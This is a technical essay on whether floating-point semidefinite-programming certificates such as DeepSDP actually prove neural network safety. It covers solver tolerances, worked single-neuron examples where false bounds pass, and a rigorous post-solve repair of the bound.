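# Floating-point soundness of semidefinite certificates for neural network safety

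## The matrix inequality behind a safety proof, and what a solver returns

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs stay within a safe set for every input in a given range. Testing cannot prove this because the range contains too many inputs to try. Such proofs matter most when a network's output has physical effects, as in a vehicle controller, or when someone may tamper with its input, for instance by altering a few pixels to change an image classifier's answer. Exact methods check the combinations of neurons that can be on or off, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Relaxations are faster but less precise. They analyze a looser description of the network, which leaves some true statements unproved.

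Semidefinite programming gives one of the tighter relaxations. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite (PSD) if it has no negative eigenvalues, and positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix that depends linearly on some unknown numbers to be positive (or negative) semidefinite. A semidefinite program (SDP) is an optimization problem with a linear objective and LMI constraints. In this approach, a safety proof is a list of numbers that makes one particular matrix PSD. Software called a solver finds these numbers using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every operation, so the resulting matrix is often PSD only up to a small error. Whether such a matrix still proves safety depends on exactly what the proof uses.

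### Safety as a question about quadratic inequalities

The best-known method of this kind is DeepSDP, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) introduced in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. It applies to feedforward networks with ℓ hidden layers:

    x⁰ = x
    xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ)   for k = 0, …, ℓ−1
    f(x) = Wˡxˡ + bˡ      (l = ℓ)

The matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold the biases, and φ applies the same activation function to each coordinate, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). The network is safe on an input set X if f(x) lies in the safe set for every x in X. A polytopic safe set is defined by finitely many conditions of the form cᵀf(x) ≤ d, so it is enough to prove each condition separately. Robustness of a classifier can be written the same way, where X contains all images within some ε of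 a given image in every pixel, and the conditions are that the correct class keeps the highest score.

The exact set of outputs is nonconvex and very hard to compute, so DeepSDP replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities that their inputs and outputs always satisfy. Any property that holds for all values satisfying these inequalities also holds for the network.

For an input confined to a box, with each xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ, the inequality is (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0. One of these per coordinate describes the box exactly. For a ReLU neuron with incoming value v and output y, the constraints are

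    y(v − y) = 0,   y ≥ v,   y ≥ 0.

The equation leaves two candidates, y = 0 and y = v, and only the larger satisfies the two inequalities, so the constraints describe a single neuron exactly at this stage. Fazlyab and colleagues add another family of constraints, which they call repeated nonlinearities. ReLU never falls and never rises faster than its argument, so for any two neurons i and j the product (yⱼ − yᵢ)((vⱼ − vᵢ) − (yⱼ − yᵢ)) is nonnegative. These constraints link neurons in different layers and noticeably tighten the bounds for deeper networks, but the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons.

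The last step is to use the S-procedure to derive the safety condition, which is also an inequality in the same variables, from the other inequalities. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, describe the procedure's basic question as when one quadratic inequality follows from a set of others. The procedure multiplies each known inequality by a nonnegative number, called a multiplier, adds the results, and checks whether the desired inequality equals this sum plus a quadratic function that is never negative. Together, the multipliers are the certificate. Lur'e and Postnikov probably used the idea first, in the 1940s, to study the stability of control systems (the S stands for stability), and Yakubovich supplied the theory in the early 1970s.

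If suitable multipliers exist, the conclusion follows immediately. The converse, Yakubovich's S-lemma, holds for a single quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly, but it can fail with several constraints. Pólik and Terlaky give the example u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0. These constraints imply uv ≥ 1, yet no nonnegative combination of them with trivially true quadratic inequalities yields it. Because a network has hundreds of constraints, DeepSDP relies only on the first direction. Finding multipliers therefore proves that the network is safe, but it may still be safe if none are found.

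### The DeepSDP inequality and its proof

Stack the input, all the activations and a final 1 into a single vector ξ = (x⁰, x¹, …, xˡ, 1). Every quadratic function of the network's variables then has the form ξᵀMξ for some symmetric matrix M. Fazlyab and colleagues build three such matrices. M_in(P) collects the input constraints with their multipliers, M_mid(Q) does the same for the activation constraints, and M_out(S) encodes the claim, scaled so that ξᵀM_out ξ = 2(cᵀf(x) − d). DeepSDP then looks for multipliers that satisfy

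    M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. The proof that this implies safety takes three lines. Let x be any input in X and ξ the vector that the network produces from it.

1. ξᵀM_in ξ ≥ 0, because x satisfies the input constraints and their multipliers are nonnegative.
2. ξᵀM_mid ξ ≥ 0, because the activations satisfy the ReLU constraints and the multipliers of the inequalities among these are nonnegative.
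3. The sum of all three terms is at most 0 by the matrix inequality, so 2(cᵀf(x) − d) = ξᵀM_out ξ ≤ 0.

It helps to turn the signs around and give the matrix a name. Let the slack matrix Z be minus one half of the DeepSDP matrix, so that the condition becomes "Z is PSD". Write γ for the input multipliers and λ, ν, η for those of the three ReLU constraints. Leaving out the repeated nonlinearities, the whole argument is then one identity:

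    d − cᵀf(x) = ξᵀZξ + Σ γᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ)
                 + Σ [ λⱼ yⱼ(vⱼ − yⱼ) + νⱼ(yⱼ − vⱼ) + ηⱼ yⱼ ]

If every term on the right is nonnegative, so is the margin on the left.

The identity shows which conditions must hold exactly. If γ, ν or η is even slightly negative, its term could be negative and the conclusion would no longer follow. The λ's can have either sign because each multiplies an expression that is zero for a true ReLU, so Fazlyab and colleagues leave them free. The signs of γ, ν and η are easy to check because these numbers are stored, and one can set a slightly negative multiplier to zero and form Z again. The first term, ξᵀZξ, is harder to check because the smallest eigenvalue of Z is not stored and must be computed or bounded. If that eigenvalue equals −ε, then ξᵀZξ can be as low as −ε‖ξ‖², where ‖ξ‖² is the sum of squares of ξ's entries. Because the last entry of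 ξ is 1, ‖ξ‖² is at least 1, so this bound is at most −ε for every input. The proof as it stands therefore needs the smallest eigenvalue to be zero or more, with no tolerance.

Even in exact arithmetic, DeepSDP's bounds are usually looser than the best possible. Fazlyab and colleagues drew random ReLU networks with ten inputs and bounded the largest output over a box. With two hidden layers, a mixed-integer program took 26 seconds on average to find the true maximum, which was 2.04. DeepSDP gave a bound of 2.52 in 8 seconds, and a linear-programming relaxation gave 7.62. With five layers, they report no exact values, but DeepSDP's average bound was 218.8, compared with 3,004.9 for the linear-programming relaxation.

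### One neuron, worked out in full

The smallest case already contains most of the difficulty. Take a single neuron y = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and the claim y ≤ d. The true maximum is 1, at x = 1. Here ξ = (x, y, 1), the input constraint is 1 − x² ≥ 0, and with ν and η set to zero the slack matrix is

        ⎡   γ    −λ/2     0   ⎤
    Z = ⎢ −λ/2     λ    −1/2  ⎥
        ⎣   0    −1/2    d−γ  ⎦

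For d = 1 the choice γ = 1/2, λ = 1 works. The eigenvalues are 0, 1/2 and 3/2, and the identity becomes

    1 − y = ½(x − y)² + ½(y − 1)² + ½(1 − x²) + y(x − y),

which anyone can confirm by multiplying out. The first two squares are ξᵀZξ, the third term is nonnegative on the input interval, and the last is zero for a ReLU. This is a complete proof that y ≤ 1.

The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1, 1). As a value of ξ, it represents the point x = 1, y = 1, where the network attains its maximum. This happens because the left side of the identity is 0 at that point, so each nonnegative term on the right, including ξᵀZξ, must also be 0.

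The entries of Z add up to d − 1 for any γ and λ, so (1, 1, 1)Z(1, 1, 1)ᵀ = d − 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of Z is at most (d − 1)/3. For d below 1, this eigenvalue is always negative, as expected for a false claim. At d = 1 it is at most zero, and it equals zero only if Z maps (1, 1, 1) to the zero vector, which requires λ = 1 and γ = 1/2. So with ν and η at zero, the tightest bound has exactly one certificate, and any other choice of γ and λ, however close, gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue.

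Once d exceeds 1 the picture changes. Put d = 1 + t with t > 0 and keep the same multipliers. For any vector (a, b, c),

    (a, b, c) Z (a, b, c)ᵀ = ½(a − b)² + ½(b − c)² + t·c²,

and this vanishes only if a = b = c = 0. So Z is positive definite. Its determinant is t/4, and for small t its smallest eigenvalue is close to t/3. A claim of y ≤ 1.003 comes with an eigenvalue of about 0.001, and small changes to the multipliers then do no harm.

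### The moment matrix, and why the best bound is singular

Every SDP has a partner. Hart (2026), in *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, writes the standard pair as follows, with A • B for the sum of the products of corresponding entries (up to a convention about symmetric storage):

    primal:  minimize C • X   subject to  Aᵢ • X = bᵢ,  X PSD
    dual:    maximize b · y   subject to  Σ yᵢAᵢ + Z = C,  Z PSD

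The unknown in the primal form is a matrix, while the unknowns in the dual form are numbers that determine the slack matrix Z. DeepSDP has the dual form, with the multipliers as those numbers. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives the corresponding primal form, in which the unknown is a moment matrix G that stands in for ξξᵀ, the table of all products of the network's inputs and activations. A real run of the network gives a G of rank one. The SDP keeps the linear conditions that the network imposes on these products and requires G to be PSD, but drops the rank condition. For the single neuron, the problem is to maximize G₂₃, the stand-in for y, subject to G₃₃ = 1, G₁₁ ≤ 1, G₁₂ = G₂₂, G₂₃ ≥ 0, G₂₃ ≥ G₁₃ and G PSD.

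Replacing each product in the earlier identity by the matching entry of G gives

    d − G₂₃ = Z • G + γ(1 − G₁₁) + λ(G₁₂ − G₂₂).

The last term is zero and the middle one is nonnegative. The first is also nonnegative because A • B ≥ 0 whenever A and B are PSD, a standard fact that Pólik and Terlaky list among their preliminaries. Hence d ≥ G₂₃ for every certificate and every admissible moment matrix. This is weak duality, in which each side of the pair bounds the other. The same substitution proves it for whole networks.

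Suppose both problems attain their optimal values and these are equal. Then every term on the right is zero. In particular, Z • G = 0, a relation between the two optimal matrices called complementarity. Since G is PSD, we can write it as a sum of terms gₖgₖᵀ, so Z • G is the sum of the numbers gₖᵀZgₖ. None of these is negative, because Z is PSD, so all of them are zero. For a PSD matrix Z, gᵀZg = 0 implies Zg = 0, so Zgₖ = 0 for every k. At least one gₖ is nonzero because G has a 1 in its corner, so Z is singular.

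The argument assumed that the optimal values of the two problems agree, which is not always true for SDPs. Azuma and colleagues use a sufficient condition for agreement, that both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal solutions on the multiplier side is bounded. But if some multipliers attain the smallest provable d, Z is singular there even when the optimal values differ. Since d appears only in the bottom right corner of Z, if Z were positive definite, d could be lowered slightly while Z stayed positive definite, so d would not be the smallest. Multipliers can fail to attain the smallest d when no admissible moment matrix is positive definite. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies this loss of strict feasibility in deep networks.

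Nor does it help if the relaxation is loose. Azuma and colleagues prove that for y = ReLU(x + b) the SDP bound equals the true maximum whenever the midpoint of the input interval is at least −b, which covers the example above. Widen the interval to [−5, 1] and the condition fails. The true maximum is still 1, but the best DeepSDP bound without further constraints is 9/8. Its proof is the identity

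    9/8 − y = ⅛(x − 2y + 2)² + ⅛(x + 5)(1 − x) + ½y(x − y).

The optimal moment matrix mixes two points, (x, y) = (−2, 0) with weight 7/16 and (2, 2) with weight 9/16. The second point lies outside the input interval, but the relaxation allows it because it requires only that the average of (x + 5)(1 − x) be nonnegative, and here the average is zero. Adding the bounds 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 as a constraint would restore the exact answer. The slack matrix now has rank one, with eigenvalues 0, 0 and 9/8. It is more singular than before, although the claim it proves holds with a margin.

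### How a solver approaches the edge

SDPs are much more general than linear programs but, as Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996) put it in their survey *Semidefinite Programming*, not much harder to solve. The usual solvers are interior-point methods. They keep Z away from the boundary of the PSD matrices by adding a penalty to the objective, and then let the penalty fade. The lecture notes *Semidefinite Programming*, from Queen Mary University of London, give the penalty as −μ log det of the matrix. It grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero from above. For DeepSDP this means minimizing

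    d − μ log det Z

for a positive μ, along with similar logarithmic terms for any multipliers that must stay nonnegative. At the minimum, the matrix G = μZ⁻¹ turns out to satisfy the conditions on a moment matrix, so that ZG = μI, where I is the identity matrix. This is a softened form of complementarity, and setting μ = 0 restores the original. As μ shrinks, the minimizers trace a curve, the central path. A solver takes Newton steps that stay near this curve while it reduces μ.

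For the neuron on [−1, 1], again with ν = η = 0, the path has the closed form d = μ + √(1 + 4μ²), and the moment matrix has G₂₃ = √(1 + 4μ²) − 2μ. The two differ by 3μ, where 3 is the size of the matrix.

| μ | Bound d | Moment value G₂₃ | Smallest eigenvalue of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1198 | 0.8198 | 0.0385 |
| 0.01 | 1.0102 | 0.9802 | 0.0034 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 + 10⁻⁸ | 1 − 2×10⁻⁸ | 3.3×10⁻⁹ |

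In exact arithmetic, all of these rows are valid proofs. The solver would stop just inside the boundary of the feasible set, with a positive definite Z and a bound very slightly above the best one. But the margin to the boundary shrinks as the bound improves, and by the time the solver stops, it is as small as the floating-point rounding errors.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses the DeepSDP inequality in two ways, which differ in how close Z comes to being singular. The first fixes d in advance and checks only whether multipliers exist. If d is well above the optimum, a solver can return a Z whose eigenvalues are well away from zero. The second minimizes d to find the tightest description of the output set, which pushes Z towards singularity.

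### Floating-point numbers and the matrix that comes back

A floating-point number in double precision, the usual format, is a whole number of at most 53 binary digits times a power of two. The fractions 1/2 and 3/4 fit exactly. One tenth does not, and the computer stores the nearest number that does. Each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division delivers the exact result rounded to a nearby representable number:

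    computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ),   |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1×10⁻¹⁶

barring results too large or too small for the format. The constant u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single operation. Errors accumulate. A sum of n products can be off by roughly n times u times the sum of their absolute values, and if large terms nearly cancel, that error may exceed the true result. Computing an eigenvalue close to zero is a cancellation of this sort.

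Computing Z introduces rounding error, because its entries combine multipliers with network weights. A second, usually much larger error arises because many solvers treat Z and the multipliers as separate variables and satisfy the equations that connect them only approximately. The solver that Hart wrote and verified, for example, keeps the dual matrix PSD by construction at every step, but satisfies the linear equations only up to a residual that must be small when the program stops. The safety proof concerns the matrix obtained by inserting the returned multipliers into the DeepSDP formula. Its smallest eigenvalue can be lower than that of the solver's Z by as much as the size of the residual. If the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's Z is 3×10⁻⁹ and the residual is 10⁻⁸, the matrix in the proof may therefore have a negative eigenvalue.

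Researchers in other fields who use SDPs to prove theorems have repeatedly met this problem. According to *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007), the approximate matrix from an SDP solver is in general not PSD and has a cluster of negative eigenvalues near zero. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016), on how many equal spheres can touch a central one, describes solutions close to the boundary of the PSD cone, with smallest eigenvalues very near zero. *Computation of minimal periods for ordinary differential equations* (2025) reports slightly negative eigenvalues, especially when the bound is close to its optimum, as complementarity would suggest. *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (2024) notes that some SDPs have only solutions with irrational entries, which floating-point numbers cannot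 represent exactly, and warns that naive reliance on numerical solvers can lead to wrong conclusions.

The neuron shows that the smallest eigenvalue can be slightly negative whether the claim is true or false. With d = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 1/2 + 10⁻⁸, the determinant of Z is −(γ − 1/2)² = −10⁻¹⁶, and the smallest eigenvalue is about −1.3×10⁻¹⁶, barely larger in magnitude than the unit roundoff. The claim y ≤ 1 is true, though this matrix does not prove it. With d = 1 − 10⁻⁸, λ = 1 and γ = 1/2, the smallest eigenvalue is about −3.3×10⁻⁹, which is within the violation of around 10⁻⁸ that solvers typically tolerate. The claim is now y ≤ 0.99999999, which is false because the input 1 produces the output 1.

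Small numerical errors are less likely to make the bound false for larger networks, because the bound is looser. Where DeepSDP's bound is 2.52 and the true maximum is 2.04, an error in the eighth decimal place will not make the bound false. But relying on this gap requires knowing that the true maximum is well below the bound, and someone who knew that would not need the certificate.

Researchers differ in how much they worry about this. Khalife and colleagues verified their quadratic constraints for individual activation functions with separate algebraic certificates and formal proof tools, and solved the inequality for the whole network with the numerical solver MOSEK. At the other extreme, *Nonexistence of strongly regular graphs via multipoint spherical semidefinite bounds* (2026) passes coefficients to its solver with 600 significant digits and still treats the output as a candidate,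 subject to an exact rational check that rejects any violation, however small. Hart asks whether a user should be confident in the solution a solver reports when it stops, and answers with a machine-checked proof that the residuals are small, assuming floating-point operations are exact. For a safety claim, the three-line proof needs a Z with no negative eigenvalue, and the solver returns multipliers for which Z is almost PSD. The narrower question here is whether that is a proof and, if not, what has to be added to make it one.

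## Accepting the solver's answer within its tolerance

The simplest view is that the multipliers count as a proof once the solver reports success with violations around 10⁻⁸. The DeepSDP experiments worked this way. Fazlyab and colleagues wrote the inequality in CVX, a MATLAB package that translates optimization problems into the form a solver expects, and passed it to MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver. Their paper reports the resulting bounds and describes no later check on the matrix. The instructions for *nn sdp*, the code of a later variant called Chordal-DeepSDP, also rely on MOSEK and go straight from running the experiments to saving tables and plots, with no mention of a check.

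There are good reasons to accept the solver's answer within its tolerance. Safety thresholds are rarely meaningful to eight decimal places, and other errors are usually much larger. Fazlyab and colleagues, for example, use DeepSDP to show that a neural controller keeps a two-dimensional linear system inside a box where neither coordinate exceeds 0.65 in absolute value. The model of that system has coefficients such as 1.2 and 0.5, which no real machine would match to eight digits. *VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012), the manual for a program written to control rounding errors, lists idealized models and uncertain parameters as separate sources of error, which careful rounding does not remove.

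A more mathematical defence is that the solver's answer is exact for a nearby problem. The solver's own slack matrix Ẑ is PSD, and it differs from the matrix Z that the returned multipliers actually produce by an error matrix E = Ẑ − Z with tiny entries. If we add E to the fixed part of the problem, the same multipliers satisfy the inequality exactly. On this view, the data are uncertain anyway, so there is no reason to prefer the original problem to this one.

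The argument is correct, but the nearby problem is not about a nearby network. Putting Z = Ẑ − E into the identity behind the safety proof gives, for multipliers with the right signs,

    cᵀf(x) ≤ d + ξᵀEξ.

So the solver's answer proves a weaker claim about the same network, and how far we can rely on it depends on how tightly we can bound ξᵀEξ. The bound depends on how large E may be when the solver stops and how large the network's activations are.

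### What the solver tests before it stops

MOSEK's *Conic Optimization*, a chapter of its manual, gives the stopping test in full. In the notation of the standard pair, with |·| for the largest absolute entry and ε for a tolerance, the test is

    |Σ yᵢAᵢ + Ẑ − C| ≤ ε (1 + |C|)
    |Aᵢ • X − bᵢ| ≤ ε (1 + |b|)   for every i
    X • Ẑ and |C • X − b · y| ≤ ε · max(1, min(|C • X|, |b · y|))

The first line checks that the multipliers and the slack matrix are consistent, and its left side is the dual residual. The second line does the same check for the moment matrix, using the primal residual. The third checks that the two objective values nearly agree. MOSEK's *Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)* lists 10⁻⁸ as the default for all these tolerances. CVX overrides them with its own default, which is about 1.49×10⁻⁸ according to Adamaszek (2019) in *setting mosek precision*.

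The test does not involve eigenvalues. The algorithm keeps X and Ẑ PSD at every step, so all of the error is in the equations. MOSEK has a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ for deciding whether a matrix is PSD, but the manual lists it among the checks on input data.

The tolerances also limit the error relative to the size of b and C, as Andersen of MOSEK explains in a reply to Nguyễn (2024), in *Which numerical value is consider as zero is mosek*. In DeepSDP, C is the part of the matrix that does not depend on the multipliers. It contains the weights of the last layer and the bound d, if the user fixes d in advance. If the largest entry of C is 100, an entry of Ẑ can be wrong by about 10⁻⁶ and the test still passes.

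Every point on the central path is a valid proof of a weaker bound, so stopping at one early would only loosen the bound. MOSEK's iterates do not have this property. They approach feasibility and optimality at the same rate, so MOSEK warns that after an early stop, neither the primal nor the dual solution is likely to be feasible. Other solvers behave somewhat better. For linear programs, HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality* notes that interior-point runs usually stop only once the gap has closed, and by then the feasibility errors are smaller than the tolerance requires.

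Two further settings let MOSEK change the problem before solving it. It replaces matrix entries smaller than 10⁻¹² with zero and issues a warning. Its preprocessing may also shift a bound on a constraint or variable by up to 10⁻⁶ if this removes an infeasibility. This is sensible for a factory schedule with a rounding error in its data, but less suitable for verification, where "infeasible" is the correct answer for a claim that the relaxation cannot prove.

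### What the status words assert

A user who does not read the log sees only a status. In MOSEK's *Accessing the solution*, "optimal" means that the values are feasible and optimal, but the chapter on termination describes the same result as approximately optimal. Härter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear program that has five variables and an optimal value of 8. The solver SDPT3 terminated successfully with a primal value of 8.000000026 and a dual value of 7.999999987.

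In MOSEK, "optimal" also means less than it did in 2014. If the solver stalls before it meets its tolerances, it tests the last solution again with every tolerance multiplied by a factor, 1,000 by default. A solution that met only these larger tolerances was then labeled "near-optimal" (MOSEK, 2014), but is now labeled "optimal". With the default settings, an "optimal" solution may therefore have relative residuals of up to 10⁻⁵.

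| Status | What the solver has established | What follows for a DeepSDP claim |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (MOSEK) | The three tests hold, if necessary with tolerances 1,000 times larger | Z is PSD up to a small error |
| Near-optimal (MOSEK, 2014) | The tests hold only with enlarged tolerances | Z is PSD up to a larger error |
| Solved/Inaccurate (CVX) | The solver reached CVX's reduced precision but not its standard one | Z is PSD up to a larger error |
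| Unknown (MOSEK) | Nothing, most likely because of numerical trouble | Nothing |
| Infeasible (MOSEK) | A matrix exists that nearly proves there are no multipliers | Probably no proof of this kind exists; the network may still be safe |

A solver's report of "infeasible" is also approximate. MOSEK's *Understanding optimizer log* describes certificates of infeasibility as varying in quality, with a good one having an objective well away from zero, a moderate norm and small violations.

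None of these words means that Z has no negative eigenvalue, and MOSEK's manual makes the user responsible for checking the quality of a solution. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for another modelling language, JuMP, warns against trusting solutions without checking them and points to a function that tests them against the original constraints. That test also needs a tolerance, and even a small tolerance can let a false claim pass.

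### A false claim that passes

A check with an eigenvalue tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts the false claim that y ≤ 1 − 10⁻⁸ for the neuron on [−1, 1], and so does MOSEK's first test. With λ = 1 and γ = 1/2 still, the slack matrix Ẑ for d = 1 is PSD and differs from Z only in the bottom right corner, by 10⁻⁸. The test permits a difference of about 2×10⁻⁸ because the largest entry of C is close to 1.

The test for infeasibility is unlikely to detect the mistake. The matrix of all ones, which comes from running the network on the input 1, proves that no multipliers exist, but the violation is only 10⁻⁸. MOSEK's default tolerance requires the errors in the equations to be at most 10⁻¹² times the violation, or 10⁻²⁰. This is far below the unit roundoff, so a computed matrix would pass only if its entries happened to be almost exactly right. Near the boundary between feasible and infeasible problems,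 the test for success is much easier to pass than the test for infeasibility.

An error in the eighth decimal place may not matter, but a wider input range can make the error larger. If the input ranges over [−100, 100], the true maximum is 100, reached at ξ = (100, 100, 1), and the exact certificate has γ = 1/200 and λ = 1/100. If we keep these multipliers and lower d to 100 − 2×10⁻⁴, then ξᵀZξ = −2×10⁻⁴. Since ‖ξ‖² = 20,001, this corresponds to an eigenvalue just above −10⁻⁸. The claim y ≤ 99.9998 therefore also passes the eigenvalue tolerance, although it is wrong in the fourth decimal place.

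MOSEK's relative test is even looser for this neuron. The largest entry of C is now about 100, so each entry of Ẑ may be off by slightly more than 10⁻⁶. If we set d = 99.96, keep γ and λ, and add 10⁻⁶ to every entry of Z, the result is positive definite, which we can check by computing three determinants. So the first test accepts the claim y ≤ 99.96, which is false by 0.04. The error grows because ξᵀEξ multiplies it by (100 + 100 + 1)² = 40,401.

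This is a worst case. The solver's iterates move towards exact feasibility, and rounding errors do not usually combine to favour the claim, so a real run might well stop at a harmless point. But the test would not detect a run that stopped at a harmful one. If the solver stalls, the factor of 1,000 applies, and the first test then permits y ≤ 0.9999 on the original interval [−1, 1].

### When the practice is harmless

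Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of Z is at least −ε and that the multipliers have the right signs. Let the activation bound B² be a proven upper bound on 1 plus the sum of squares of all inputs and activations. Then ξᵀZξ ≥ −εB², and therefore

    cᵀf(x) ≤ d + εB²   for every input x in X.

The violation is harmless if the safety threshold exceeds d by at least εB². For the neuron, B² is 3 on the first interval and 20,001 on the second, so with ε = 10⁻⁸ a claim can be false by at most 3×10⁻⁸ on the first and about 2×10⁻⁴ on the second. The claim y ≤ 99.9998 is false by almost the maximum for the second interval.

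For small networks with inputs and activations of order one, the condition will nearly always hold. Rounding a computed bound of 2.5163 up to 2.52, for example, already leaves more than enough margin. Larger activations are more of a problem. At ε = 10⁻⁸, one neuron with a proven bound of 1,000 adds a million to B² and 0.01 to the required margin, so a hundred such neurons add 1. The true activations may be much smaller, but B has to be calculated from proven bounds.

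ε can exceed the tolerance in the solver's settings, because errors of up to τ in each entry of an N × N matrix can move an eigenvalue by as much as Nτ. The largest networks in one of the experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues have two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, so N = 403. If no entry of C exceeds 1, MOSEK's default gives τ = 2×10⁻⁸. The eigenvalue could then be as low as −8×10⁻⁶, or −8×10⁻³ after a stall, before any multiplication by B². Actual errors are probably far smaller, but the solver's status does not include them.

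I expect the defenders of common practice are right in most cases where the claim has a visible margin. But identifying those cases requires B² and a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Z, and the solver returns neither. Computing both rigorously gives a valid, slightly weaker bound that doesn't depend on the tolerance.

### Wrong answers on record

Documented failures have errors much larger than 10⁻⁸. *mosek incorrectly declares solution as optimal* (Araújo, 2022) describes an SDP from quantum information theory whose optimal value is provably 0. A published paper had reported 0.00094. For one form of the problem, MOSEK 9.3 returned 0.000049 with the status "optimal", although an indicator in the log that should approach 1 was 0.534. For the other form, it returned 0.00093 with the status "unknown". When Araújo set the factor of 1,000 to 1, the status for the first form also changed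 to "unknown".

Andersen replied that this was not a bug, that the problem was probably ill-posed, that strange things can happen with such problems in 64-bit arithmetic, and that the default factor suits the average customer. Suiting the average customer is a reasonable policy for a general-purpose solver. Araújo answered that the problem merely lacks strict feasibility. Verification may differ from the average customer's work in this respect, because semidefinite relaxations for deep networks also tend to lose strict feasibility. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* reports slightly negative values, around −4×10⁻¹⁰, for a quantity that cannot be negative if the activation bounds are valid. The paper attributes the sign to numerical error, even though the computations used 512 bits.

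Program verification offers a closer parallel to neural network safety. An invariant is a statement that holds every time a program reaches a given point, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming*, show how to search for one with an SDP. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, presents a loop that replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁, starting anywhere in a disk of radius 1.5. Numerical optimization produced the supposed invariant

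    1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷x₁⁴ − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷x₂⁴ ≥ 0.

Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, the left side is about −2.4 after three passes through the loop. The output contained no warning of this. Roux also reports that a degree-six invariant published by Adjé, Garoche and Magron in 2015 is wrong, while other invariants found this way are correct and have formal proofs.

Härter and colleagues write that solvers also occasionally declare a feasible problem infeasible, or the reverse, and the status codes in their own software indicate only that a problem "might be" infeasible. For DeepSDP, a wrong "infeasible" only leaves the user without a proof. The error is more dangerous when someone searches for a moment matrix that violates the safety claim, because "infeasible" then means that the network is safe.

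## Repairing the bound after the solve

Another view is that the user need not trust the solver, because the inequality cᵀf(x) ≤ d + εB² holds for any multipliers with the right signs, as long as no eigenvalue of Z lies below −ε. The user can therefore take the solver's multipliers, find an ε that satisfies this condition, and loosen the bound from d to d + εB². Poor multipliers may make the bound weak, but it will still be valid.

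### The repair, step by step

Suppose a solver has returned multipliers γ, λ, ν, η and a bound d. The repair has four steps.

1. Set every negative γ, ν or η to zero. The λ's may keep either sign.
2. Compute Z again from the corrected multipliers and the network's weights, and discard the solver's own slack matrix. Interval arithmetic does this safely: it stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards, so the exact Z is certain to lie between two known matrices.
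3. Find a number τ ≥ 0 and a proof that no eigenvalue of Z is below −τ. The next section explains how to prove this in floating point.
4. Claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d + τB², rounding the right side up.

This is the inequality above with τ in place of ε. Adding τB² to both sides of the identity behind the safety proof gives the new claim an exact certificate of its own, with τ as one extra multiplier for the constraint ‖ξ‖² ≤ B²:

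    d + τB² − cᵀf(x) = ξᵀ(Z + τI)ξ + τ(B² − ‖ξ‖²) + (terms in γ, λ, ν, η)

No term on the right is negative, because step 3 shows that Z + τI is PSD.

This argument does not depend on the solver's tolerance, its status or the gap between its two objective values. Setting a multiplier to zero changes Z, but step 3 measures the effect of that change together with all the other errors.

For the neuron y = ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], where B² = 3 and the true maximum is 1, the repair gives:

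| γ | λ | d | Smallest eigenvalue of Z | Repaired bound d + 3τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.00178 | 1.0054 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 10⁻⁸ | −3.3×10⁻⁹ | 1 + 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ |

The last row is the false claim y ≤ 1 − 10⁻⁸ that passed the solver's test. The repair restores y ≤ 1, apart from an excess in the sixteenth decimal place. A proven τ is always a little larger than the true violation, so a real computation would give a slightly higher bound. In the middle row, λ is wrong by 10 percent, but the bound is still within 0.6 percent of the best one. The first row uses no multipliers and still gives a true statement.

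The repair also corrects the larger error on the interval [−100, 100], where MOSEK's first test accepts y ≤ 99.96. The smallest eigenvalue of Z there is about −2×10⁻⁶ and B² is 20,001, so the repaired claim is y ≤ 100.00004.

The repair loosens the bound by τB², which depends on the violation that actually occurred, not on the largest one the solver's tolerances allow. When activations are large or the solver has stalled, this can still loosen the bound too much to prove the claim. B² is also valid only if the neuron bounds used to compute it are sound, which is a separate question.

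### The general theorem

In 2007 Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, proved a result of this kind for all SDPs. Take the standard primal problem, which minimizes C • X, with matrices of size s × s. Choose any numbers y whatsoever and put D = C − Σ yᵢAᵢ. Suppose that δ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of D, and that no feasible X has an eigenvalue above x̄. Then the optimal value is at least

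    b · y + s · min(0, δ) · x̄.

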